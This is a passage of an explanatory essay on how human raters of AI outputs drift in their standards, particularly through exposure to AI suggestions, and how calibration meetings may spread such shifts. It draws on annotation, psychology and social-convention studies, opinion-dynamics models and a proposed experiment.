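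Comparing newcomers with existing raters can't detect the drift once it is in the guidelines, as when a lead rewrites the clause on unsourced health answers to match what raters already accept. Newcomers who read the new clause will accept such answers too, so the two groups will agree closely even though they judge independently. Krippendorff distinguishes replicability from two other kinds of reliability. Stability is whether the same person codes the same documents the same way again, and accuracy is whether codes match a trusted standard. He considers evidence of replicability stronger than evidence of stability, which is reasonable for testing whether instructions are clear. But to test whether a pool of raters has shifted, the same people need to judge the same documents again.

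### Scoring old papers again

When a testing program uses the same essay question in two years, it needs to know whether this year's students wrote better or this year's raters were more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe the usual method, which they call trend scoring. This year's raters score a sample of last year's papers, and analysts compare the new scores with the old ones. The papers haven't changed, so a consistent difference must come from the scoring.

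Kappa between old and new scores measures how often they match. To find a shift in leniency, analysts need to test whether the new scores are higher or lower on average. In the example at the start of this section, comparing how many answers each rater accepted in the two sets of verdicts would have shown a rise from 40 to 60.

Even then, a poor choice of papers can make standards appear to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose last year's raters accepted 80% of papers, and a second rater scoring the same papers that year would have accepted 90% of those the first accepted and 40% of those the first rejected. The second rater would also have accepted 80% overall (90% of 80 plus 40% of 20). Now suppose an analyst picks 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, to have enough of each, and this year's raters apply exactly last year's standard. They will accept 45 of the first group and 20 of the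 second, or 65 in all, compared with 50 last year. The raters will seem much more lenient, but only because the analyst included too many borderline rejections.

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, had already calculated that the selection of papers can distort both the usual test of averages and the rate of exact agreement. In a large simulation, Donoghue and Sgammato found that the usual test raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of papers at each score, but not when it matched the original distribution. They recommend comparing this year's scores with second scores given last year, separately for each original score. In the example, the baseline would be 90% and 40%, and this year's raters would match it. This method raised false alarms in about 2% of simulated cases without drift and detected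 real changes in more than three-quarters of cases on average, though it did worse with samples of 50 papers.

When testing programs find a shift, they may treat the question as two different questions, one for each year, so the change in scoring doesn't distort the comparison between students. In extreme cases they drop the question from the second year's results. An AI developer has a harder choice, because it may already have trained a model on the shifted verdicts.

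A judge that can't change can also serve as a fixed point. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) examines whether reviewers at a machine learning conference have changed their taste in writing. The papers also changed over the years, so a change in which papers got high scores wouldn't be enough to show that the reviewers had changed. The researchers therefore had a machine with a fixed scoring rule rate the same papers. Any trend in the machine's scores must come from the papers, and they treat the difference between that trend and the human one as a change in the reviewers. The machine can be a poor judge as long as it is wrong in the same way every year. If a company keeps its original reference answers, it can likewise measure drift against them, even if it has since decided that some of them were mistaken.

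## How using AI shifts raters' judgments in the same direction

When all raters drift in the same direction, the cause is usually something that affects all of them. An AI system can be such a cause because it can give hundreds of raters the same verdicts, including the same mistakes. If the raters come to judge as it does, their judgments shift in the same direction.

### Where raters come across AI judgments

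Many raters see a label that a model has already chosen. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes the dominant way to combine people and language models as having a model label everything and sending people only the cases it is unsure about. The paper doesn't count how many projects do this, and a team that works this way can hide the model's label from its raters. But teams have a reason to show it, because correcting a label seems quicker than starting from nothing.

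Other raters see an AI-written critique pointing out possible flaws in the answer they are judging. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests such critiques to help raters, but warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Developers seldom publish how many of their rating projects use critiques.

Raters may also consult a chatbot privately. The closest figures are for people who answer online surveys. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) paid 250 people on two work platforms to complete a survey about drones, and recorded their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They estimated that the share who used a chatbot to help write at least one answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked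 not to use AI appeared to have used it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing some written by a language model.

These figures can't be applied directly to raters, who may work under contract and on monitored software. Xu and Malkin looked for chatbot help with writing, so the figures may also miss the use that matters most here, asking a chatbot which of two answers is better. A rater who does this can then click a button without pasting any text into the form.

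Everyone who rates AI outputs is also exposed to AI through the answers they read. Someone who reads 200 answers a week in the same confident, neatly organized style may start to treat that style as normal. How much this changes their verdicts is uncertain.

### Suggestions on subjective questions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much suggested labels change people's judgments when several answers are plausible. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 quotes about Covid and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some worked without help, while others saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, either listed under the quote or already highlighted as answers.

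Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided and 38% when the themes were already highlighted. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People did about as well as before on questions that tested their understanding of the task.

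Majorities of raters working alone found 4 quotes in which someone based their vaccine decision on data, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's match with the human labels was 0.47 when raters worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. A developer who made reference answers from the assisted labels would be testing GPT-4 partly against its own suggestions.

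Moving toward the model isn't necessarily a mistake. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, a model caught clues that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that some food "doesn't look vegetarian". Unaided workers may also have missed some of the extra themes that GPT-4 found. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have applied a different idea of what a theme means, which people adopted when they accepted its labels. They had no independent standard for deciding between these explanations. They also note that specialists might resist suggestions more than crowd workers do.

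*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. Two people checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. When they later worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. Two people are too few to rule out a larger effect, and what they learned about the model's labeling from the first 40 texts may have influenced their unaided work.

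### Checking suggestions against a rule

Suggestions can mislead people even when a question has a definite answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's, but they had written the figures themselves so that they could plant errors.

People caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the written rules about which emissions count. Raters of AI outputs spend much of their time on this last kind of judgment. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of the missed errors may have been hard to spot regardless.

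Showing people three wrong AI suggestions at the start, rather than three correct ones, did not clearly help them catch later errors, and neither did offering a bonus to the most accurate 10%. Attitudes toward AI mattered more, because skeptics overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Raters in the same pool will therefore probably shift by different amounts, and a company that recruits AI enthusiasts may get a pool that shifts further.

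### Errors that continue without the AI

A rater who accepts a wrong suggestion makes one bad verdict, but if she learns the model's mistake, she will repeat it on cases where she sees no suggestion. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented medical task. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and diagnosed whether a patient had a disease based on which color was more common. Some received advice from a supposed AI that was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

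The task was easy. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who never had AI advice misjudged about 6% of the 40/60 images, while those with advice misjudged 35%. After the researchers switched the advice off, people who had received it still misjudged 18% of these images, compared with 5% for the others. On images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was correct, people who had worked with the AI gave the answer that matched its error 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. This matters for raters because many of their cases are also ambiguous.

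In the third experiment, two groups worked both with and without the AI, in opposite orders. People who started with it misjudged 37% of the 40/60 images while it was on and 33% afterwards. People who started alone misjudged 7%, but 37% once the AI was on. Having already done the task well did not protect them, even though 81% of the participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the task with different messages at the start to test whether a warning would help. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image on which the AI was always wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two versions, one in which the AI missed the disease and one in which it reported disease where there was none.

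| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second, 198 people online | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third, 243 people online | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
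| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups did better in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the difference between groups was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted phase, and not after the AI was turned off. In the third, the warning hardly helped while the AI was on, and the difference afterwards, 15% with a warning against 24% without, was not significant. The researchers still concluded that the warning worked, because the people who had read it did not differ significantly from those who had never had advice. Warnings did not clearly change how people judged the ambiguous images in any of the experiments. A warning is easy to give and probably helps a little, but a company should not rely on it.

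The online versions took about 14 minutes, so they don't show whether the habit would last until the next day. Raters who see the same model's verdicts every working day may keep the habit even if it would otherwise fade quickly.

### Bias that grows with repeated contact

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and back to other people, in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad and half were more happy, but people called 53% of them sad. An image-recognition model trained on these answers called 65% sad.

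New participants then judged sets of faces alone, saw the model's answer to each one, and could change their own. They called 49.9% of the sets sad before they started using the model, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they had learned to see more sadness rather than just copying the model.

Projects like *WhoSaidIt* show the model's label only after the rater has made an initial judgment, to avoid anchoring. This protects the rater's judgment of that case. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also judged first, and seeing the model's answers afterwards still changed how they judged the next cases.

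People's judgments did not shift when their partner was another person instead of the model. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with a person and 33% of disagreements with the AI. Part of the difference came from trust. Participants who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI did become more biased, though less than those who knew they were working with the model. The rest came from the AI's answers, which were more strongly and consistently biased than people's. Raters can more easily pick up a bias from a model that favors the same kind of answer every time than from a somewhat lenient colleague who is strict on some days.

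The model exaggerated the original bias more when its training labels were noisier. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and flipped just enough to make 53% of them "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it called every set sad. If reward models behave similarly, inconsistent raters who share a slight bias could produce a strongly biased system. This favors calibration meetings, which reduce inconsistency, though they may not remove the shared bias.

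In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm always overestimated, by about 25 percentage points on average. After 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates had risen by about 2 points, and in a follow-up with 50 people and more rounds, the average bias reached 5 points. These effects are small compared with the algorithm's error, but the bias was still growing. Participants also thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, though both had influenced them equally. Asking raters whether AI has affected their judgment is therefore unreliable.

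People can also pick up a bias without receiving any advice. Glickman and Sharot showed participants pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was a financial manager. People who had looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such shift. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a rater reading one model's output all day, although a stereotype about a profession differs from a taste in writing.

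### When AI improves judgment

The same learning can make people more accurate. In the dots experiment, people who worked with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. Raters who move toward a model that judges well will also become more accurate, but they will still shift in the same direction.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind on a task close to real rating work. People recruited online checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Working alone, they matched the reference answers 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% by majority vote. An AI fact-checker matched them 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the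 AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict, confidence or explanation, they relied on the AI too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, because this helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as raters gained practice, the benefit faded until the evidence alone no longer helped, and the forms of help that steered people most made them less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps it for a year could make its best raters less accurate.

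### Ten raters with one source

Averaging several raters' verdicts cancels their errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose each rater's error on a case has two parts, one that all the raters share and one of their own, and that both vary from case to case. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error and r the correlation between any two raters' errors, which here is also the share of the variance that comes from the common part. Averaging n raters divides the variance of their own parts by n but leaves the common part untouched. The variance of the average is therefore

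σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows this variance as a fraction of a single rater's.

| Number of raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.505 |

When r is 0.5, ten raters are worth slightly less than two independent ones, and adding 90 more barely helps. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since the experiments described above did not measure r for raters who share a model. The formula also leaves out any constant bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

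Shared errors may also be concentrated in a few kinds of cases. Vicente and Matute's participants made almost no mistakes on images that the AI judged correctly. A correlation calculated over all the images would have understated how similar their errors were on the images it misjudged.

Agreement in a calibration meeting is weaker evidence when the raters have used the same AI. Suppose four raters are each right 70% of the time on hard cases, where "accept" and "reject" are equally likely to be correct. If all four independently accept an answer, the probability that they are right is 0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴), or about 97%. If they each privately followed the advice of the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, the probability is still 70%. They may also give similar reasons, because the chatbot supplied them. A moderator who doesn't know about the chatbot will think the four reached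 the same conclusion independently.

Using different chatbots might not restore much independence. Schroeder and colleagues compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama. On the 0-to-1 scale, the two models' agreement with each other was 0.62, but their agreement with the unaided human majority was only 0.47 and 0.44. Two raters who each rely on a different model could therefore agree with each other more often than either would agree with a colleague who worked alone.

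## Whether a few shifted raters can move the whole pool

Suppose two raters in a pool of ten have become more lenient because they started asking a chatbot about hard cases. If the ten never discuss their verdicts, the shift stays with those two, but if they meet every month and settle on a shared reading, the other eight may move toward the chatbot's standard without ever having used it.

### Averaging, and staying attached to a first view

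The usual mathematical starting point is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and at each step everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

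Suppose rater A accepts 60 of 100 answers and rater B accepts 90. In each discussion, A gives both opinions equal weight, while B gives three-quarters of the weight to her own. After one discussion, A accepts 75 and B 82.5. After two, they accept about 79 and 81, and with more discussions both approach 80. In this model, the result is closer to B's starting point because she gives more weight to her own opinion, whether or not she is right.

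If B gave no weight to A, A would end up at 90. One person who never moves eventually brings everyone who listens to them, directly or through others, to the same view, unless someone else also never moves. A chatbot's standard does not usually change when a rater disagrees with it, so it is in effect an extra member of the pool who never moves.

People do not always converge so fully. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a version in which people stay partly attached to their first opinion:

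xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ × (weighted average of everyone's opinions) + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

sᵢ measures how open person i is to influence. When sᵢ is 1, the formula is the same as DeGroot's, and when it is 0, the person's rating never moves. Suppose eight raters start at 60 and two at 75, they all weigh one another equally, and each has an openness of 0.5. The eight settle at 61.5 and the two at 69. The pool's average is 63, the same as if they had all agreed, but a supervisor could still notice the 7.5-point gap between the two groups.

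Some of the evidence on individual judgment fits this version better. Sherif's participants converged less closely if they had first judged alone, and Deutsch and Gerard's conformed less if they had already written down an answer. Neither model includes what people say to each other, so a good argument can appear only as a change in the weights.

### Two raters with a lenient assistant

The following example illustrates how repeated contact with an AI system could shift a whole pool's standard. Its numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them in a labeling pool. Ten raters each accept 60 of a fixed set of 100 answers, and an AI system accepts 75. Two of the raters use the AI, and each month they move halfway toward its standard. At the end of each month, all ten raters meet and adopt their average standard.

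In the first month the two AI users rise to 67.5. The average of the ten is then 61.5, so the pool has moved 1.5 points. In the second month the two start from 61.5 and rise to 68.25, which brings the average to 62.85. Each month a fifth of the raters close half of the remaining gap, so the pool as a whole closes a tenth of it. After t months the pool has moved

15 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

points, which is 9.8 after 10 months and 13.2 after 20. It keeps approaching 15, although eight of the ten have never used the AI.

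Without meetings, the same two raters would change the pool much less. They would soon accept nearly 75 answers each, but the others would stay at 60, so the pool's average would never rise by more than 3 points. The meetings do restrain the AI users, who are at 61.5 after the first month instead of 67.5. But the other eight take on part of their shift, and the AI users shift again before the next meeting.

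The shift also becomes harder to trace. The two shifted raters arrive at the first meeting 7.5 points more lenient than their colleagues, but at the eleventh only 2.6 points more lenient, because the others have moved most of the way to the AI's standard.

Two changes to the assumptions make a large difference. If the raters use the AI for only one month, the pool moves 1.5 points and stays there. And if something pulls the whole pool back toward its original standard, such as rereading the guidelines, the drift has a limit. Suppose that each month the pool moves a tenth of the way to the AI's standard and a tenth of the way back to the original, with both moves measured from where it stood at the start of the month. The two pulls balance halfway, at 7.5 points. More generally, if the monthly pull toward the AI is a and the pull back is b, the pool settles at

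15 × a / (a + b)

The pool settles at 5 points with one AI user (a = 0.05) and at 10 points with four (a = 0.2). If the AI users stop, the pull back gradually removes the shift, but a pool that had moved 7.5 points would still be 2.6 points too lenient ten months later.

The table shows how far the pool's average has moved under each arrangement, including two in which the meeting adopts the median view.

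| Arrangement | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI users, no meetings | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Two AI users, meeting adopts the average | 1.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 15 |
| The same, but they use the AI for one month only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same as the second row, with a pull back to the original standard | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
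| Two AI users, meeting adopts the median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six AI users, meeting adopts the median | 7.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15 |

### Average or median

The median of ten raters is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth when they are ranked from strictest to most lenient. Two lenient raters who use AI rank ninth and tenth, so the median is the same whether they accept 68 answers or 100. The other eight stay where they are, and each meeting brings the two back to 60.

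With six AI users, the two middle scores, the fifth and sixth, both come from raters who have shifted. The meeting then moves everyone 7.5 points in the first month, compared with 4.5 if it had adopted the average. Using the median therefore protects a pool while fewer than half of its members have shifted, but speeds up the change once more than half have. Deciding each case by majority vote has much the same effect, while compromising on a scale gives results closer to the average.

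The size of the pool matters less than the number of people who set its standard. If two of 300 raters use the AI and the whole pool averages its views, the pool shifts about half a point after 10 months. But if five leads set the standard for all 300, and two of them use the AI, the pool shifts 13.4 points in the same time.

The example's least realistic assumption is that raters agree fully after every meeting. If each rater instead moves only halfway to the average at each meeting, the pool still moves 8.0 points in 10 months, compared with 9.8 under full agreement. A more serious doubt is whether agreeing on a few discussed cases changes how raters judge the rest. Raikes and colleagues found that a meeting added little to what exam markers had learned from written explanations. If meetings change raters' everyday verdicts only slightly, a shift will spread slowly or not at all.

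### How long an imposed norm survives

In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell tested whether people pass on a standard after those who introduced it have left. They used Sherif's setup, in which people in a dark room estimate how far a light seems to move. Confederates posing as participants called out estimates of 15 or 16 inches, while groups without confederates typically settled near 4. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one by one with new participants, and then replaced the earliest participants too. Each newcomer learned the norm from whoever was still in the room.

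The exaggerated estimates persisted for several replacements after the last confederate left, but they fell steadily toward the ordinary level. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline to each newcomer guessing slightly lower than the people they learned from. They had thought more confederates might make the norm permanent, but the number had no clear effect.

MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, argued that the planted norm had been too extreme to last and had allowed almost no variation. They repeated the experiment with groups of four high school students. In one condition the three confederates gave estimates between 9 and 15 inches, and in another between 15 and 21. Groups without confederates mostly stayed between 2 and 8. In each generation all four people called out 30 estimates, and then one of them was replaced. The table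 shows the share of a group's estimates that fell within the planted range after the last confederate left.

| Generation without confederates | Moderate norm (9–15 inches) | Extreme norm (15–21 inches) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Second | 83% | 28% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Sixth | 37% | 1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth of these generations had heard a confederate. In the moderate condition, 72% of that generation's estimates were still in the planted range. By the eighth generation, the groups in the two conditions averaged 7.3 and 6.5 inches, compared with 4.6 for groups that never had confederates, though the difference was no longer statistically significant. Each condition had only two groups, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast between the conditions is large.

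If AI shifts a rater's standard, the shift is more likely to be moderate than extreme. Colleagues would reject a rater who suddenly accepted everything, but accepting a few more unsourced answers than before is still within the range of reasonable readings, so staff turnover alone would remove the shift only slowly.

The return to normal in these experiments also depended on people having an ordinary range of estimates to return to. MacNeil and Sherif point out that outside the laboratory the pull of such a range is often too weak to change a norm, and they cite English spelling, an arbitrary system that has survived for centuries. For raters, the closest equivalent to that range is how a newcomer would interpret the guidelines alone. Its pull may be strong when the rule is clear ("reject any answer that gives a wrong dose") and weak when it isn't ("reject answers that are not well supported").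 If the guidelines themselves have changed to match the shifted verdicts, they won't pull newcomers back.

How long a shift lasts may also depend on how much effort the new standard takes. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which groups of three played a number game by an assigned method, with members replaced one at a time. Groups assigned a complicated method had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, while groups assigned an easy method kept it through all 11 generations, although others would have worked just as well. Accepting a confident answer takes less work than looking for its sources, so a lenient shift may last longer than a strict one of the same size.

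### Minorities that do not give way

The planted norm began with a majority of confederates, three of the four people in the room. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, asked how small a group can overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired two members, who both typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

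The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of 6% of the others used the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the population adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

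The averaging model can't produce this pattern, because even a tiny minority has some effect in it. The median rule does produce a threshold, but at half the group. Centola and colleagues explain their lower threshold by assuming that people choose whichever name has worked best in their recent encounters. A person who remembers about 12 encounters can meet enough confederates by chance to decide that the new name is now the safer choice, and then starts using it with others.

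Two AI users in a pool of ten would be below the 25% mark and three would be above it, but a pool with two is not necessarily safe. Centola and colleagues expect the threshold to vary with features of the setting, such as how much people remember, and note that emotional commitment to an established habit can add resistance. In the simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a new convention did not spread when fewer than 19% of the simulated people were committed to it, and it always spread quickly above 25%. Between the two, the outcome depended on how many of the others were "explorers", a type of simulated person whose presence sped up the change.

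Naming a face also has no right answer, and people earned money only by matching. Raters whose pay or job depends on their agreement score have a similar incentive, so they should resist a small minority and then switch quickly once it grows. Raters who can point to a sentence in the guidelines have another reason to hold out.

The confederates in this experiment never changed their minds, while real raters who use AI will listen to their colleagues and may give way. They are still comparable to a committed minority because they go back to the same system after each meeting. Several raters who use it will also push in the same direction without having agreed to. Small pools can shift by chance as well. In one well-known model covered in *The emergence of consensus*, a review of mathematical models, even a minority with no special commitment always has some chance of winning over the majority.

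### When the source is a machine

The people in these experiments learned from other people. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) tested whether something learned from an algorithm passes down a chain of people. Their 177 participants looked for the highest-scoring route through a small network in which each move gained or lost points. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even when these lead to larger gains. Each participant watched the previous player's solution, then entered their own for the next player to watch.

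The researchers built 1,600 chains of eight players. In half of them, an algorithm designed to explore first moves that lose points played second. Nobody knew whether the previous player was a person or a machine. On networks where people's caution worked against them, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they would have in an all-human chain. The next person gained about 13 points, which could have been due to chance, and later players gained nothing. For solutions with equal scores, people copied fewer moves from the algorithm than from other people, and in the all-human chains they also copied less from solutions that included large losses.

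In a simulation, the team found that the benefit disappeared when a single algorithm appeared only at the start of a chain, but lasted under some conditions when algorithms and people were mixed throughout. The invented pool of ten raters shows the same contrast between one month of AI use and continued use, provided that something pulls the raters back. Someone who consults a chatbot every week keeps reintroducing whatever colleagues have forgotten or rejected.

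A larger experiment found that strategies discovered by machines can also survive without further contact with the machines. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, recruited 1,155 people for a similar task, in which the best strategy was again to accept early losses. They formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the best strategy through training. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and practiced by repeating that player's moves.

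Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the strategy unaided, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines. In nine of these, some people in every later generation still used it, and in the other six it died out. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% chose to learn from a machine. In each later generation, about 30% to 50% of people described the strategy in their own words.

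Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the strategy lasted longer in the second. People in the 2025 experiment could choose the best of five models, rather than seeing only one predecessor, and had more practice with the model's solutions. The three machines also gave the strategy a stronger start. The researchers propose that people preserve a machine's discovery if it is hard to find without help, possible to learn, and visibly better. In their simulation, machines had no lasting effect when people chose at random whom to copy.

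Leniency is easy to learn, but raters can also become lenient without AI, and whether leniency looks better depends on how the company scores them. A rater who accepts an answer about a mole gets no score showing whether that was right, but raters often see how well their colleagues match the reference answers. If those reference answers came from labels that people made with AI suggestions, as in the case Schroeder and colleagues warn about, raters who judge like the AI will score best. Their colleagues will have good reason to copy them, and the shift will spread even if it makes the pool less accurate.

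### An AI system that takes part in the discussion

Some teams may bring an AI's verdict into the meeting. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) studied a related situation with 480 people in Japan. In a text chat, an AI agent tried to persuade each participant to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second agent, Yuu, played another person the first agent was trying to persuade. Yuu objected at first, then either gave in during the third of five turns or stayed skeptical to the end.

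Participants' acceptance rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave in. Those who had chatted with Yuu beforehand and then saw it give in changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a 5-point scale, than those whose Yuu stayed skeptical. Evidently, seeing a peer change its mind can affect someone in the same conversation, even when the peer is artificial.

However, the comparison with participants who had no Yuu weakens the title's claim. Those participants changed their attitude by 0.36 points more than participants with a skeptical Yuu, so an unconvinced peer clearly reduced persuasion. But a persuaded Yuu did not produce significantly more change than no Yuu. Part of the jump in the third turn may have been recovery, because Yuu's early objections had held participants back. This suggests that in a calibration meeting, one person who openly disagrees could slow the spread of a shift, but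 it is weaker evidence that one convert could start it. The participants were also discussing their own eating habits, which are reasonably a matter of personal choice, and the study did not test whether they would pass the new attitude on to others.

Companies also use panels of AI judges that exchange views. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a preprint, simulated networks of 18 to 42 AI agents that read and reacted to one another's posts about policy proposals. When two agents argued for opposite sides, reading one of their posts was associated with a small shift toward its author's side. Over ten rounds, these shifts added up to between a sixth and a third of the scale. Reposts and comments by agents with no instruction to persuade had a much smaller effect, except in one of the four models. When only one agent was trying to persuade, the researchers found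 no consistent effect from its posts or from the other agents' reposts and comments. The agents rarely mentioned changing their views in their posts, even when a separate measure showed a change.

These results concern language models, and the researchers did not compare them with human data. The results are relevant to a company that lets AI judges read one another's verdicts, but they do not show how human raters influence each other.

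### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to follow an AI-induced shift from a few raters, through calibration meetings, to colleagues who never used the AI. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that much of the research on people and AI is about one person working with one system. Glickman and Sharot came closest, but their participants picked up the bias from the model and did not shift when they worked with another person. This is evidence against the idea that a shift spreads whenever colleagues see each other's verdicts, though those participants saw only answers and heard no arguments.

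A direct test would need groups of about ten raters who work from the same guidelines. Researchers would first measure how many of a fixed set of 100 answers each person accepts. They would then assign whole groups at random to four conditions:

| | Monthly meetings | No meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Two members use a lenient AI | Do the other eight shift? | Does the shift stay with the two? |
| Nobody uses an AI | How much do meetings alone change standards? | How much do standards change anyway? |

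The researchers would mainly need to measure the standard of the eight raters who never see the AI. Those eight would have to judge the fixed answers alone, some days after each meeting, so that the researchers could tell a lasting change from agreement during the meeting. If the eight became more lenient only in groups that both met and included AI users, the shift must have spread through the meetings.

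Such an experiment would have to run for months. Suppose comparable groups' average standards vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers would need about 175 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point shift predicted after one meeting in the averaging example. After five meetings the predicted shift is 6.1 points, and about 11 groups in each condition would be enough. A small study of a single meeting would therefore probably find no effect, even if shifts do spread.

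Three additions would answer most of the remaining questions. Some groups could have six AI users instead of two, to look for a threshold. Other raters could skip the meetings and receive only the written rulings, to test whether the rulings alone can spread the shift. The researchers could also take the AI away after six months and replace the raters one at a time, as Jacobs and Campbell did, to see how many newcomers it takes before the original standard returns.

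## Ways to run calibration that keep drift visible

A company that employs raters can run calibration so that shifts in their judgment show up in its records. Most methods keep some judgments independent of colleagues, the meeting or AI, but each method misses some kinds of shift.

### First scores that stay on file

The easiest change is to keep each rater's scores from before the discussion. Raters score the shared cases alone, and the company stores those scores where nobody can edit them. When the meeting agrees on a verdict, the company records it next to the first scores instead of replacing them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* did something similar, keeping its original labels after the raters relabelled everything.

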